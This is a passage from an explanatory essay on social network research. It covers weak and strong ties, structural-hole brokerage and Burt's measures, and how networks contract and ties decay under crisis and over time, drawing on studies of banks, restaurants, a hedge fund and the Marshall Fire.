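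Granovetter conceded that lifelong West End residents must have had acquaintances, but he doubted that these acquaintances connected different cliques. Hardly any West Enders belonged to formal organisations and few worked in the area, so they mostly met new neighbours through existing friends. Charlestown, another working-class part of Boston, which fought off its renewal plan, had many local organisations, and most of its men worked nearby.

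The comparison is suggestive, but it fits Gans's explanation about as well. Local organisations introduce people from different circles, but they also give them practice in running meetings and choosing leaders, which Gans thought the West End lacked. Granovetter had no network data from either neighbourhood and called his own account speculation. To test it, someone would have had to map the friendships and acquaintances in both places before the demolition.

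### Can strong ties alone connect a community?

Granovetter also considered a West End in which every tie was strong and the forbidden triad never occurred. Each resident's friends would all be friends with one another, and because nobody can keep up more than a few dozen close friendships, the neighbourhood would consist of isolated cliques. On this reasoning, any community that relied only on strong ties would be fragmented.

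In *Networks of strong ties*, Shi, Adamic and Strauss checked this with data from two online networks. Club Nexus was a site for Stanford University students, and BuddyZoo contained the contact lists of users of AOL's instant messenger. They were interested in information too sensitive to share with acquaintances, such as a company's merger plans or a scientist's unpublished idea. They counted a tie as strong if the two people had at least one other contact in common, and deleted all other ties.

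| Network | Measure | All ties | Strong ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club Nexus | People in the largest connected group | 2,246 | 1,763 |
| Club Nexus | Average steps between two people | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| BuddyZoo | People in the largest connected group | 124,672 | 122,066 |
| BuddyZoo | Average steps between two people | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Both networks held together, and paths became only slightly longer. The losses were mostly at the edges. In Club Nexus, 239 people dropped out because they had only one tie, which cannot be part of a triangle. Outside the main group, the largest remaining group had six members. But the share of pairs who could reach each other fell from 72% to 51%, a considerable loss if the person who needs a warning can no longer be reached.

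The networks stayed connected because circles of friends overlap. A student may have close friends in a choir and close friends in a laboratory who have never met. A community evidently contains enough of these "forbidden triads" for strong ties to connect most of its members. The student can pass a confidential message from friends in the choir to friends in the laboratory without telling any acquaintances.

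However, one shared contact is a low standard for a strong tie. Two people who barely know each other may have a friend in common, and the typical BuddyZoo tie had 13 shared contacts. When Shi and colleagues required at least 25, the average path length more than doubled. When they required 47, the largest connected group had only 233 people.

A message is less likely to get through on a longer path because it can fail at every step. If each person has an 80% chance of passing it on, it gets through seven steps about 21% of the time but 15 steps only 3.5% of the time. A community can probably rely on its moderately strong ties for confidential news, but not on its closest circles alone.

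The definition also leaves out the friendships that matter most to Krackhardt and Stern. If A2 and B2 are old friends but share no contacts, their tie counts as weak however close they are. The two online networks therefore show that overlapping circles can connect a community but provide no evidence about isolated friendships between groups.

Relying on overlapping circles can leave fewer people connected. Shi and colleagues compared random networks made entirely of triangles with ordinary random networks that had the same number of ties. When people had three ties on average, the largest connected group contained 76% of them in the triangle networks and 94% in the ordinary ones. In each triangle, two ties are enough to connect all three people, and the third tie could have connected one of them to somebody new.

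### Arranging friendships

Managers cannot order people to become friends, but they can influence who meets. Siciliano and Whetsell list several ways to do this, including project teams with members from different units, regular meetings between departments, mentoring programmes, and bonuses based on group performance. They note that research on public organisations has rarely tested such attempts to change a network.

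The results so far are mixed. *The evolution of social networks through the implementation of evidence-informed decision-making interventions* followed three Canadian public health units through a programme that encouraged staff to use research in their decisions. At first, staff in all three units tended not to form or keep ties with other divisions. This tendency later weakened in only one unit, where the new ties mostly ran from front-line divisions to the one responsible for supervision and administration. It grew stronger in another. Creating friendships was not the programme's main aim, but its results suggest that shared training will not reliably bring divisions together.

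An experiment with university students had more encouraging results. Two months before their first term, the students met in 17 randomly formed groups of three to eight people. *Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships* reports that 15% of all friendships in the first week of term were between members of the same group. At most about 6% of all possible pairs of participants were in the same group. Some of the difference would have occurred anyway, because members of each group were on the same study programme.

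New students are unusually eager to make friends, and these groups did not span rival departments. An organisation that wants friendships between its units should probably introduce many more people than it expects to become close, and do so well before it needs those friendships.

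## Brokers: whom they serve and how they fail

Two groups with few friendships between them often depend in a crisis on one or two people who happen to know both. Suppose that A3 notices that the software the two teams share is sending unusually large files, and B4 finds that somebody has changed an access password. Each fact has an innocent explanation, so neither engineer thinks to alert the other team. But A1 hears about the files from A3 and the password from B1, and realises that together they point to a break-in.

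Noticing that two groups hold matching pieces is only part of a broker's work. The teams may use the same word for different things, so A1 has to translate. B2 has never met A3 and may wonder whether A3 exaggerates, so someone B2 trusts has to vouch for A3 and then pass requests and replies between the teams. Stephen Cunnion only had to notice that a chat-room message belonged on ProMED, because a single posting was enough.

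*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) describes four levels of brokerage. At the simplest, the broker makes each group aware of the other's interests and difficulties. At the next three, the broker carries a useful practice from one group to another, draws an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, or combines elements from both into something new. A sudden crisis probably leaves time mainly for the two simplest levels. They can still matter a great deal, since Burt blames much of the conflict in organisations on people misunderstanding the constraints on colleagues in other groups.

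### Measuring a broker's position

Burt's measures rest on the idea that a contact adds little if that contact mostly knows the same people. Effective size is the number of contacts a person has, minus the overlap among them. If all ties count equally, it is

effective size = n − 2t/n

Here n is the number of the person's contacts and t is the number of ties among them. On average, each contact knows 2t/n of the person's other contacts.

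In the example of two groups of five, A1 has five contacts: four teammates and B1. The teammates have six ties among themselves, and none of them knows B1, so A1's effective size is 5 − 12/5 = 2.6. A2 has four contacts, also with six ties among them, so A2's effective size is 4 − 12/4 = 1, which means the four contacts count as one source of news.

Constraint measures how far a person's time and energy lead back to the same contacts. For person i and contact j, it is

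c_ij = (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

where p_ij is the share of i's time and energy that goes to j, and q stands for each of i's other contacts in turn. Adding up c_ij for all contacts gives the person's total constraint. A1 gives a fifth to each contact. For each teammate, the sum in brackets is 1/5 + 3 × (1/5 × 1/4) = 0.35, and for B1 it is just 1/5. The total is 4 × 0.35² + 0.2² = 0.53. The same calculation for A2, using only the ties within the A team, gives 0.77. A lower figure means that the person spans more structural holes.

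A person scores better on both measures when their contacts do not know one another. If A1 introduces A2 to B1, A1's effective size falls from 2.6 to 2.2. If A1 introduces all four teammates to B1, it falls to 1, the same as A2's at the start. The teams are then much better connected, but by this measure A1 is no longer a broker.

### Good ideas that went nowhere

Burt used constraint to study 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them what one thing they would change to improve it, and 455 replied with an idea. Two senior managers then rated how much value each idea could create, without knowing whose it was.

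| Constraint on the manager | Average rating of ideas | Ideas both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.4 | 14% |
| Medium | 1.7 | 37% |
| High | 1.5 | 43% |

The judges also preferred the ideas of higher-ranking managers, but rank no longer predicted the ratings once Burt controlled for constraint. Burt also checked whether talent could explain the result, since talented people might attract more varied contacts. Among 114 managers who had completed the company's leadership course, networks predicted the ratings of their ideas, but course grades did not. This makes talent a less likely explanation, although a course grade is a rough measure of it.

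Brokers also did well in their own careers. In Burt's model, managers with very low constraint had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average raise the following year, compared with 28% for those with the highest constraint.

The company gained much less. Ten months after the survey, Burt asked the supply-chain executive about 100 of the most promising ideas. The executive knew of only 16 people who had tried to win support for their idea. Most managers had discussed their ideas mainly with their closest colleagues, while the few who acted had talked to more distant contacts.

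A broker who sees that two groups hold matching pieces of a problem may likewise use the insight to impress a manager and never tell the other group. The company's rewards evidently did not prevent this, and they did not close the gaps between its units.

### Keeping people apart and bringing them together

Kwon and colleagues (2020) note in *Network Brokerage* that scholars often picture brokers as entrepreneurs who use their position for private or collective goals. Brokers can serve one kind of goal at the expense of the other. A joining broker introduces the two sides to each other, while a separating broker keeps them apart and controls what passes between them. For example, A1 might tell the A team that only A1 can handle the difficult people in the B team, and tell the B team much the same about the A team.

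Obstfeld (2005), in *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation*, gave the joining broker the Latin name *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", in contrast to the older *tertius gaudens*, the third who profits from the separation of others. He distinguished four things that a broker can do:

1. Carry messages between parties who have no prospect of meeting.
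2. Keep parties apart on purpose and exploit the gap.
3. Introduce them, or help them work together, and step back.
4. Introduce them and go on coordinating their work.

A broker who carries messages between parties is therefore not always doing harm by keeping them apart. Two governments that refuse to talk may need a go-between, and introducing them would achieve nothing. In an emergency, a broker can quickly introduce parties who are willing to talk. Continuing to coordinate between them takes far more time, but it may be necessary if they still misunderstand each other after meeting.

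Obstfeld surveyed the professional staff of a division that designed cars for a Detroit manufacturer, asking about their part in 73 innovations. People who liked to bring others together were more involved in innovation, and so were those whose contacts knew one another. Burt, by contrast, found the best ideas among people whose contacts did not know one another. Obstfeld explains the difference much as Burt reconciles brokerage with closure: gaps between contacts supply ideas, but carrying them out takes people who can work together. The fate of the 100 ideas at the electronics company fits this explanation well. However, only 152 of the 440 people surveyed replied, and they reported on their own involvement, so enthusiastic people may have overstated both their helpfulness and their achievements.

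A chart of who knows whom cannot show which kind of broker someone is. *Brokerage as a process* (Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis, 2014) therefore separates a broker's position from their behaviour. The same person may also behave differently with different contacts. *How Do Brokers Broker?* reports that brokers more often pass on information through short-term dealings with colleagues outside their long-standing network, and that they tend to stay in the middle in such dealings. This pattern is worrying in a crisis, when many contacts are new.

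### Investment banks after the dot-com crash

Two studies of real crises appear to disagree about brokers. In *Network advantage*, Shipilov, Li and colleagues (2023) examined US investment banks before and after the 2000 crash in internet shares. They distinguished two kinds of broker, both of which link partners who do not deal with each other. An exclusive broker is the only bank linking its partners, while other banks also link a shared broker's partners.

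Exclusive brokers performed on average more than 7% better than otherwise comparable banks, according to ESMT Berlin's *Exclusive brokerage and organizational performance in market crises*, an account by one of the researchers. Shared brokers gained little. The crash increased exclusive brokers' advantage, and the researchers found similar results for the 2008 financial crisis.

The proposed explanation is that an exclusive broker can look for new business relationships while still profiting from the sectors it knows, and no rival can combine the same partners' ideas. For example, the asset manager Legg Mason became much more of an exclusive broker after the crash and improved its performance by more than 20% in a year.

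The crash surprised the market, so banks probably had not arranged their partnerships in anticipation of it. But the partnerships were not random. A bank that connects many otherwise unconnected partners may have a better reputation or better staff, and either could also help it through a crash. The researchers compared similar banks to reduce this problem, but they could only account for differences that appear in the data.

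Exclusivity also takes effort to maintain. The same account compares it to an insurance policy, because a bank has to watch its partners and sometimes intervene to keep them from meeting through somebody else. This effort does not benefit the partners.

### A restaurant chain in early 2020

Li and colleagues took a much less favourable view of go-betweens in their COVID-19 study of 111 restaurants in one Chinese barbecue chain. When diners stopped coming, kitchen staff and waiters had to work out together how to sell takeaway meals and find new customers. A manager could encourage the groups to talk to each other directly or have every group report to the manager.

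In May 2020, the researchers gave the employees, about 35 per restaurant on average, a list of their colleagues and asked how often they had communicated with each before 20 January. In June they asked the same question about the period since the outbreak. Each manager's brokerage score was effective size divided by number of contacts, which for A1 would be 2.6/5 = 0.52. The researchers compared the change in each manager's score with the network among the rest of the staff.

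Managers responded in different ways. The average score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.66, but scores fell by at least 0.06 in a quarter of the restaurants and rose by at least 0.09 in another quarter. The main results are standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.21, for example, means that a one-standard-deviation larger increase in score went with staff paths 0.21 standard deviations longer.

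| Predictor | Outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in manager's brokerage score | Average path length among staff | 0.21 |
| Rise in manager's brokerage score | Density of staff network | −0.34 |
| Rise in manager's brokerage score | Clustering of staff network | −0.41 |
| Average path length among staff | Adaptation | −0.32 |
| Density of staff network | Adaptation | 0.28 |
| Clustering of staff network | Adaptation | −0.01 |
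| Adaptation | Growth in customers | 0.28 |
| Adaptation | Trend in personnel costs | −0.30 |

Density is the amount of communication as a share of the maximum possible, and clustering measures closure. All the coefficients were statistically significant except the one between clustering and adaptation. So where managers became more central as go-betweens, messages among the staff took longer paths and fewer colleagues talked directly, and both were associated with poorer adaptation.

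The manager could be central to the network without causing problems, as long as other people also talked to one another. Where more of the staff talked often with the manager, paths were shorter (−0.24) and the staff network was denser (0.41).

However, the effect on business results is small. Multiplying the coefficients gives an effect of about −0.02 standard deviations of customer growth through path length (0.21 × (−0.32) × 0.28) and about −0.03 through density. During the crisis, a manager's brokerage score had almost no correlation with customer growth (−0.01).

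The results do not prove that managers caused the difference. Employees described the "before" network from memory four months later, after an upheaval that may have coloured their memories. Li and colleagues argue that employees recalled the earlier period easily because the outbreak was such a sharp break, but they accept that some bias is possible. Employees who had left by May were missing from the lists. Staff also rated their restaurant's adaptation in the same month as they described the crisis network, so those in a restaurant that was coping well may have started to talk more, or may just have described everything more favourably.

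Part of the link between managers and staff networks is also arithmetic. If a manager is in contact with all n members of staff and every tie counts equally, then

brokerage score = 1 − density × (n − 1)/n

When staff talk to one another more, the manager's score falls automatically, whether or not the manager introduced them. In the real data, ties varied in strength and managers were not in close contact with everyone, but the same conversations among staff still enter both measures. Consistent with this, the researchers found no significant effect on staff networks when they measured instead how often the manager lies on the shortest path between other people.

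The study also had no direct information on what the managers intended, so it is safer to conclude that restaurants adapted better when their staff talked directly with one another, without crediting managers who made introductions.

### The broker's gain and the group's

The two studies are compatible because Shipilov and colleagues measured how well the broker did, while Li and colleagues measured how well the whole restaurant did. A bank can profit from standing between partners who would have been better off dealing directly. Nobody measured what happened to those partners, so the 7% may include money that would otherwise have gone to them.

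The settings also differ. Banks compete and can choose new partners after a crash. A waiter and a cook in the same restaurant have to solve the same problem by the weekend, and neither gains much if the manager knows something the other doesn't. Most emergency responses are more like the restaurant in this respect, though a crisis involving rival companies resembles both.

An exclusive position is also available to only a few banks. If every bank followed the advice to link partners whom nobody else linked, they would soon be linking the same ones, and all would become shared brokers.

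Two teams are safer in a crisis if several people link them, but the banking results suggest that each additional broker reduces what the others gain from the role. Twenty pairs of people can reach each other only through A1, who would lose this monopoly by introducing A2 to B2. If an organisation wants A1 to do so anyway, it probably has to reward A1 for making the introduction. Promoting people because everyone depends on them encourages them to keep their contacts apart.

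### Too many messages for one person

Even a well-meaning broker can handle only a limited number of messages. Suppose A1 can deal with an average of ten messages an hour, and that messages arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. According to a standard result of queueing theory, the average time from a message's arrival until A1 has dealt with it is 1/(10 − m) hours, where m is the number of messages arriving per hour.

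| Messages per hour | Average time until A1 has dealt with a message |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |

The number of messages nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but the delay becomes ten times as long. Above ten messages an hour, the backlog keeps growing. If 15 arrive every hour, about 20 are waiting after four hours. In the phone records that Bagrow and colleagues studied, the number of callers near the scene more than tripled after the bombing. A similar increase would take A1 from five messages an hour to more than 16.

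Brokers who keep others apart make this worse for themselves because every exchange has to go through them. *The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes* (2023) combines a five-month study of emails among 1,536 university employees in South America, a survey of 242 employees in the United States and an experiment with 273 employed adults. Across the three studies, such brokers were at greater risk of burnout, and then of abusive behaviour towards colleagues. The experiment makes it less likely that this link exists only because irritable people prefer to keep others apart.

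ESMT Berlin reports that Professor Quintane, one of the researchers, suggests giving brokers regular breaks from the role. That is sensible in an office, but during an emergency messages keep arriving, so A1 can rest only if someone else knows both teams well enough to take over, or if the teams no longer need A1 for every question.

### Altered messages and divided loyalties

Messages can also change as brokers pass them on. A message from A3 to B3 goes through A1 and then B1, which takes three handovers. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving a technical detail, the detail reaches B3 intact about 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 90% if A3 and B3 talk directly. The risk is higher when a broker translates specialist language into plain words, because the broker may drop an important qualification.

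With only one route to the A team, B3 can't easily notice such an error. A second broker would let B3 compare two versions and ask about the differences. It is even simpler for the broker to forward the original message along with the translation. For anything complicated, the broker should probably put the two experts in touch and let them decide.

Some of a broker's errors are deliberate. In the dispute over six engineers, A1 has good reason to make the fault sound worse to the B team than it is. If A1 is completely fair, A1's own teammates may complain that this fairness is losing them engineers. A broker with friends on both sides, like the popular employee at Silicon Systems who was torn over the union vote, may say as little as possible to either just when both need information.

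Brokers can also put their own interests ahead of those of both groups. Burt acknowledges that brokerage has helped people succeed in organised crime and fraud as well as in legitimate careers, and cites an analysis of chief executives' monopolies on information at Enron and WorldCom. Even a law-abiding broker who enjoys being indispensable has a reason to delay introducing the two groups until the crisis is over.

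Two groups with opposed interests can protect themselves by each having their own broker, or by sharing one who gains nothing from the outcome. For example, someone respected by both AI safety and AI ethics researchers may help them more than a loyal member of either camp. That person may be hard to find, and may know less about the details than people on either side. It also helps to agree in advance on what the broker may keep confidential, because a broker who has promised secrecy to each side separately may be unable to warn either.

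### When nobody can reach the broker

Suppose two teams are linked only by brokers, people who know both teams well, and each broker has a 20% chance of being unreachable on the first day of a crisis. With one broker, the teams have a 20% chance of having no link that day. With two brokers whose absences are independent, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Brokers' absences in a crisis are rarely independent, because one event can make several of them unavailable, as it can with friends who live in the same place. A power cut or a failed phone network can cut off two brokers at once. If they have the same employer, its lawyers may tell all staff to stop talking to outsiders. They may also be in the same emergency meeting, since everybody wants people who know several groups to attend.

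Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that makes all the brokers unreachable. To keep each one's total risk at 20%, each must also have a chance of about 11% of being unreachable when no such event occurs. The chance of having no link is then:

| Number of brokers | Independent absences | Absences with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When brokers share a cause of failure, a second broker still helps considerably, but a third adds almost nothing, and adding more cannot bring the risk below 10%. It would be better to find a second broker in another city, with a different employer and another means of communication.

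The link between the A team and the B team is more fragile than it appears from these figures, because it needs both A1 and B1 to be reachable. If each has an independent 20% chance of being unreachable, the chance of having no link is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. A separate tie between A2 and B2 would reduce that chance to 0.36², or about 13%.

One broker's absence can also overwhelm another. If two brokers split 15 messages an hour equally and each can handle ten an hour, a message takes 24 minutes on average, including the time it waits. If one broker is missing, the other receives all 15 and falls further behind every hour. A backup therefore needs spare capacity, which looks wasteful in quiet times.

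A whole department can act as a broker in the same way. At the electronics company, Burt mapped the ties among 89 of the most senior managers in the supply chain. Of 514 ties, only 15 directly linked managers in different business units, while 178 involved corporate headquarters. When he removed the headquarters managers from the map, the average path between the others rose from 3.2 to 5.2 steps. A crisis would have much the same effect if the people at headquarters spent the first day answering to the board, the press and the authorities. The units would therefore need some direct contacts who know they may call each other without asking first.

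## How ties decay, contract under stress and revive

Permission to call another unit directly helps only if people use it, and under pressure they may instead call the colleagues they know best. A chart of who knows whom, drawn up in a quiet month, can therefore overstate how many ties people will use in a crisis. Some acquaintances on it will also have lost touch by then. But it may leave out former colleagues who have not spoken for years and would still answer each other's calls.

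In the two-team example, the chart shows A1–B1 as the only tie between the teams. In a crisis, A1 may be too busy with teammates to call B1, or may find that B1 changed jobs a year ago. A5 and B5 once shared an office and could put the teams back in contact within minutes, but the chart leaves out their tie because nobody who drew it thought to ask about them.

### Messages at a hedge fund

*Social Networks Under Stress* (Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg, 2016) analysed all the instant messages that the decision-makers at a large hedge fund exchanged with one another and with outsiders in 2010 and 2011. The data covered about 22 million messages among 8,646 people, 184 of whom worked at the fund. The study examined whether traders turned to acquaintances for new information when a share price moved sharply, or relied more on the people they already talked to most.

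For each stock and each day, they mapped who had exchanged messages mentioning that stock. They counted a day as a shock if the stock's price changed by more than 5% between the market's open and close, after changing by no more than 5% on each of the previous three days. They measured clustering by how often two of a person's contacts had also messaged each other about the stock. To measure tie strength, they ranked each person's contacts by the number of earlier messages and calculated the share of the day's ties that were with the top 10%. They also calculated the share of ties with people outside the fund.

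On shock days, clustering and tie strength were higher than usual and the share of outside contacts was lower. The researchers say the network "turtles up". Most of these measures returned to normal within one or two days. *Social Networks under Stress* (Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg, 2019), a later version of the paper, adds that employees talked relatively more to others in the same role.

The shifts in tie strength and outside contact were very small. After the researchers controlled for the stock, the day of the week, the previous two days and market-wide volatility, the coefficient on the price change was 0.0010 for tie strength and −0.0009 for outside contact. If price changes were measured in percent, a 5% move went with a rise of half a percentage point in the share of strong ties and a slightly smaller fall in the share of outside contacts. If they were measured as fractions, the shifts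 were a hundred times smaller. With so many messages, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. The coefficient for clustering was much larger, at 0.159, though it may be on a different scale.

The share of outside contacts can fall even when their number rises. If 10 of the 30 ties about a stock normally involve outsiders, and a shock raises these numbers to 14 out of 45, the outside share falls from 33% to 31% despite four more outside ties. Something like this may have happened at the fund, because more employees joined the conversation about a stock when its price moved a lot.

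Clustering can also rise for two different reasons: colleagues are talking to one another more, or a bridging tie has lapsed. A1 has five contacts, who form ten pairs, and six of those pairs know each other, so A1's clustering is 0.6. If A1 stops messaging B1, it rises to 1, because the other four contacts all know each other.

Did turning inward lead to worse decisions? Romero and colleagues counted a trade as mistimed if the fund would have got a better price by waiting until the next day. The fund mistimed about 20% of its purchases and 23% of its sales. Trading the same shares on random days would have raised the share of mistimed trades by two percentage points and cost about $40 million more, so the traders evidently had some skill in timing.

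The pattern of messages was a better predictor of well-timed trades than price changes were. It also helped predict when the fund would suddenly trade a stock it had left alone for four to nine weeks. Predictions based on price changes and earlier trading were right less than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the pattern of messages raised this to over 68%. But these results do not show whether the fund traded better or worse when its networks turned inward, and the researchers left that question open.

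*Bulls, bears and turtles*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, suggests that the findings may apply to police officers facing a terrorist attack or health workers facing an outbreak. That is possible, but a 5% move in one stock is part of a trader's ordinary work. An event the fund had no routine for might have produced a much larger shift, or led people to seek outside experts.

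### Who still met after the Marshall Fire

A disaster can also break up a network by forcing people to leave. In *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties*, Raipat, Aldrich and Yabe (2026) studied phone-location data from around the Marshall Fire, which struck Colorado at the end of December 2021. They counted two residents as tied if their phones were within 30 metres of each other for at least five minutes at the same café, park, library or similar place. To focus on leisure time, they included only evenings and weekends and excluded places in the neighbourhoods where either person lived or worked.

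Before the fire, the average person had about 20 such encounters a month (a "mean weighted degree" of 19.94). Afterwards the average fell 48%, to 10.33. This lower average covers only people who still appeared in the network, and their number fell from 4,816 to 1,538. The number of pairs who met fell 85%, from 20,971 to 3,241.

Some of this decline might have happened without the fire. The researchers compared October and November with January and February, when people in Colorado have less reason to spend time in parks. The Omicron wave of COVID-19 also peaked in the United States in January 2022. A comparison with a similar town that did not burn would help separate the effects of the fire from those of winter and Omicron.

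Raipat and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the fire had only removed people. They took the network from before the fire and removed as many residents of each neighbourhood as had left, choosing those whose earlier behaviour made them most likely to leave. Everyone else kept their old ties. The model predicted 7.32 encounters per person, compared with the 10.33 observed, so the people who remained met one another more than their earlier habits implied. The extra meetings were largely at restaurants, museums and recreation centres, and at some sites that served as evacuation centres.

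The researchers then compared bonding ties, between people of similar race and income, with bridging ties, between less similar people whose contacts overlapped little:

| Kind of tie | Encounters before | Model's prediction | Encounters after | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding | 13.91 | 5.93 | 7.49 | 46% |
| Bridging | 17.95 | 13.48 | 8.91 | 50% |

Bridging and bonding ties fell by almost the same amount, although the researchers concluded that bonding ties are resilient and bridging ties fragile. At the extremes of the reported confidence intervals, bridging ties could have fallen by 44% to 59% and bonding ties by 43% to 50%. The contrast comes mostly from the model, which predicted that bridging ties would fall by only 25% and bonding ties by 57%. If those predictions were wrong, there is little difference between the two to explain. Even after the fire, people had more encounters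 through bridging ties than through bonding ties.

The classification is also rough. The researchers did not know anyone's race or income, so they assigned both at random in proportion to the make-up of each person's neighbourhood. They repeated the assignment 100 times. They acknowledge that the area is fairly wealthy and homogeneous, so a "bridging" tie may connect people who differ only slightly.

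More fundamentally, the study defines a tie as being in the same place, so it counts strangers who eat at neighbouring tables and misses old friends who talk on the phone every night but don't meet. Raipat and colleagues describe these ties as opportunities to interact, and found similar patterns when they required pairs to meet at two separate places. The study is therefore good evidence that a disaster can destroy the settings in which people run into acquaintances, but much weaker evidence about whom they would call for help.

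Clustering fell from 0.36 to 0.26 after the fire but rose at the hedge fund on shock days. The traders were all still at work and could choose whom to message. Residents who had moved away had much less choice, and each departure also broke up triangles among the people who stayed. How a network changes under stress depends a good deal on whether the crisis displaces people.

### Who turns inward under threat

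The usual explanation for turning inward is threat-rigidity theory, which the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981. They argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they already know. In organisations, decisions also move to fewer people near the top. Both changes make people more likely to do what they have practised. This helps when the threat is familiar, such as a fire everyone has drilled for, but can be disastrous when the threat calls for something new.

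Suppose the software in the two-team example fails in a way nobody in the A team has seen before. The theory predicts that A1 will spend the morning with A2 to A5, going over explanations that fitted earlier failures. The team leader may also insist on approving every message to outsiders. If B4 saw the same failure last month, the A team could have learned the answer from B4, but it has stopped looking outside the team.

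The hedge fund's messages fit this account only partly. Traders relied more on close colleagues when prices moved, but they did so in either direction. A fund can lose money when a stock rises if it has bet against it, so some of the rises were probably threats too. Still, uncertainty or a heavier workload could explain the pattern just as well as fear.

Edward Smith, Tanya Menon and Leigh Thompson found in *Status Differences in the Cognitive Activation of Social Networks* (2012) that whether people turn inward when their job is threatened depends on their status. Kellogg Insight's *Status and the Social Network* (2014) explains that they distinguished between everyone a person knows, the people who come to mind in a given situation, and the people the person actually asks for help. Someone with 200 contacts may think of only ten on the day they lose their job, so they won't ask the other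 190 for help.

The researchers first analysed a 1985 national survey in which 806 Americans described the people with whom they discussed important matters. Among respondents who saw themselves as high-status, those who feared losing their job named more people, and more varied ones, than those who felt secure. Among respondents who saw themselves as low-status, those who feared losing their job named fewer people, who were more likely to know one another.

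A small network might make someone feel insecure, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 108 students to imagine a dream job and told them at random that it was safe or at risk. When the job was at risk, students who considered themselves high-status listed a wider circle of contacts, and those who considered themselves low-status listed a narrower one. Random assignment rules out small networks as the cause of the feeling of threat. However, the students only had to list names in a laboratory, which takes much less courage than phoning a distant acquaintance after being fired.

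Srivastava (2015), in *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations*, found almost the reverse. In two experiments, employees imagined an upheaval at work and said which colleagues they would discuss it with. Some learned that they stood to lose from the change, and others that they stood to gain. The numbers of colleagues that his statistical models predicted for each group were:

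| Participants | Expecting a gain | Expecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 158 leaders at a health care company | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 129 employees of various organisations | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Lower-ranking people among the 129 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Managers and executives among the 129 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

People chose more contacts when facing a loss, and the increase was largest among lower-ranking people. Srivastava's explanation is that people work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain, and that talking to colleagues takes work. Managers may also want more contacts but have fewer colleagues at their own level to turn to.

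The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. Smith and his colleagues compared threatened people with secure ones, while Srivastava compared people who expected to lose with people who expected to gain. Someone about to be promoted may keep quiet to avoid seeming boastful, which would make the threatened group look talkative by comparison. Srivastava also mainly measured how many colleagues people named, and a person could name more colleagues while still naming only close ones.

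How much influence people believe they have over their lives may also matter. Srivastava found that when people imagined a situation they had little control over, those who generally believed they controlled their own lives chose more contacts, while those who attributed outcomes to luck or other people chose fewer. Among the health care leaders, the first group went from 3.8 contacts to 4.4, and the second from 4.4 to 3.6.

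The evidence gives enough reason to worry that some people, including junior staff who may be the first to notice a fault, will retreat to their closest friends under threat, though it does not support a general rule that people do this. An organisation can guard against this with little effort by listing in advance whom to call outside the team, so that the choice does not depend on who comes to mind. It can also give the job of calling to someone who will not be busy fixing the problem.

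### How quickly bridges lapse

Ties also disappear in quiet times. Burt's *Bridge Decay* (2002) followed the working relationships of bankers in one large organisation and found that about nine in ten bridges in one year were gone the next. At that rate, a banker with ten bridges would have to build nine new ones every year to stay at ten.

The figure is less alarming given how Burt measured it. *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts* (Raeder, Lizardo and colleagues, 2011) reports that once a year for four years, the bankers named the colleagues with whom they had had "frequent and substantial business contact" over the previous year. A tie counted as lost if the banker no longer named the colleague. Two bankers who finished a joint deal in December and had little business contact the next year would therefore count as having lost their tie, even if either would gladly have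 taken the other's call.

Bridges are especially vulnerable to decay because the two people have no shared contacts to bring them together. If A3 and A4 stop talking, they will still meet at the team's lunches and hear about each other from A1, A2 and A5. A1 and B1 have nobody to remind them of each other if they stop talking.

Phone records support this explanation. Navarro, Miritello and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal patterns behind the strength of persistent ties*, studied 13,708 ties between mobile phone users over 19 months. They measured each tie during the middle seven months and counted it as decayed if the two people did not call each other in the last six months. Ties between people with no shared contacts were more likely to decay, and the probability of decay differed by as much as 50% between ties with the least overlap in contacts and those with the most.

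However, the timing and number of calls predicted decay much better than shared contacts did. Ties were more likely to last when people called each other at regular intervals than when they called in bursts separated by long gaps. A short monthly call to a friend in another organisation may therefore maintain the tie better than one long conversation at an annual conference. The records do not prove that regular calls make friendships last, since people may call regularly because they are already close.

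Navarro and colleagues also found that a tie had most likely decayed once a silence lasted more than eight times the usual gap between calls. For the average gap of 14 days, that threshold is 112 days, or almost four months. It would be about four weeks for two people who normally speak twice a week, and two years for two who speak every three months. Six months of silence can therefore be a sign that the first pair's tie has decayed, but it would not be unusual for the second pair.

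Most ties that disappear do so early. *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network* (2007) reports that fewer than 40% of phone ties remained after 15 days, but more than 20% remained after a year. The share surviving after time *t* fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.25), which agrees with Burt's study of bankers. If the curve holds exactly, a year-old tie has a 2^(−0.25) ≈ 84% chance of surviving another year, while a month-old tie has a 13^(−0.25) ≈ 53% chance.

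Raeder and colleagues likewise found that a tie's age, the amount of calling and whether both people made calls were good predictors of whether it would survive the next few weeks. So contacts made at an event just before a crisis are the least reliable, and anyone who wants a bridge to last has to follow up soon. *Bridge Decay* said there was "almost no research on the stability of interpersonal relationships", and *Ties that last* (2013) still found that network research dealt almost exclusively with how ties form.

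### A budget of 100 hours a year

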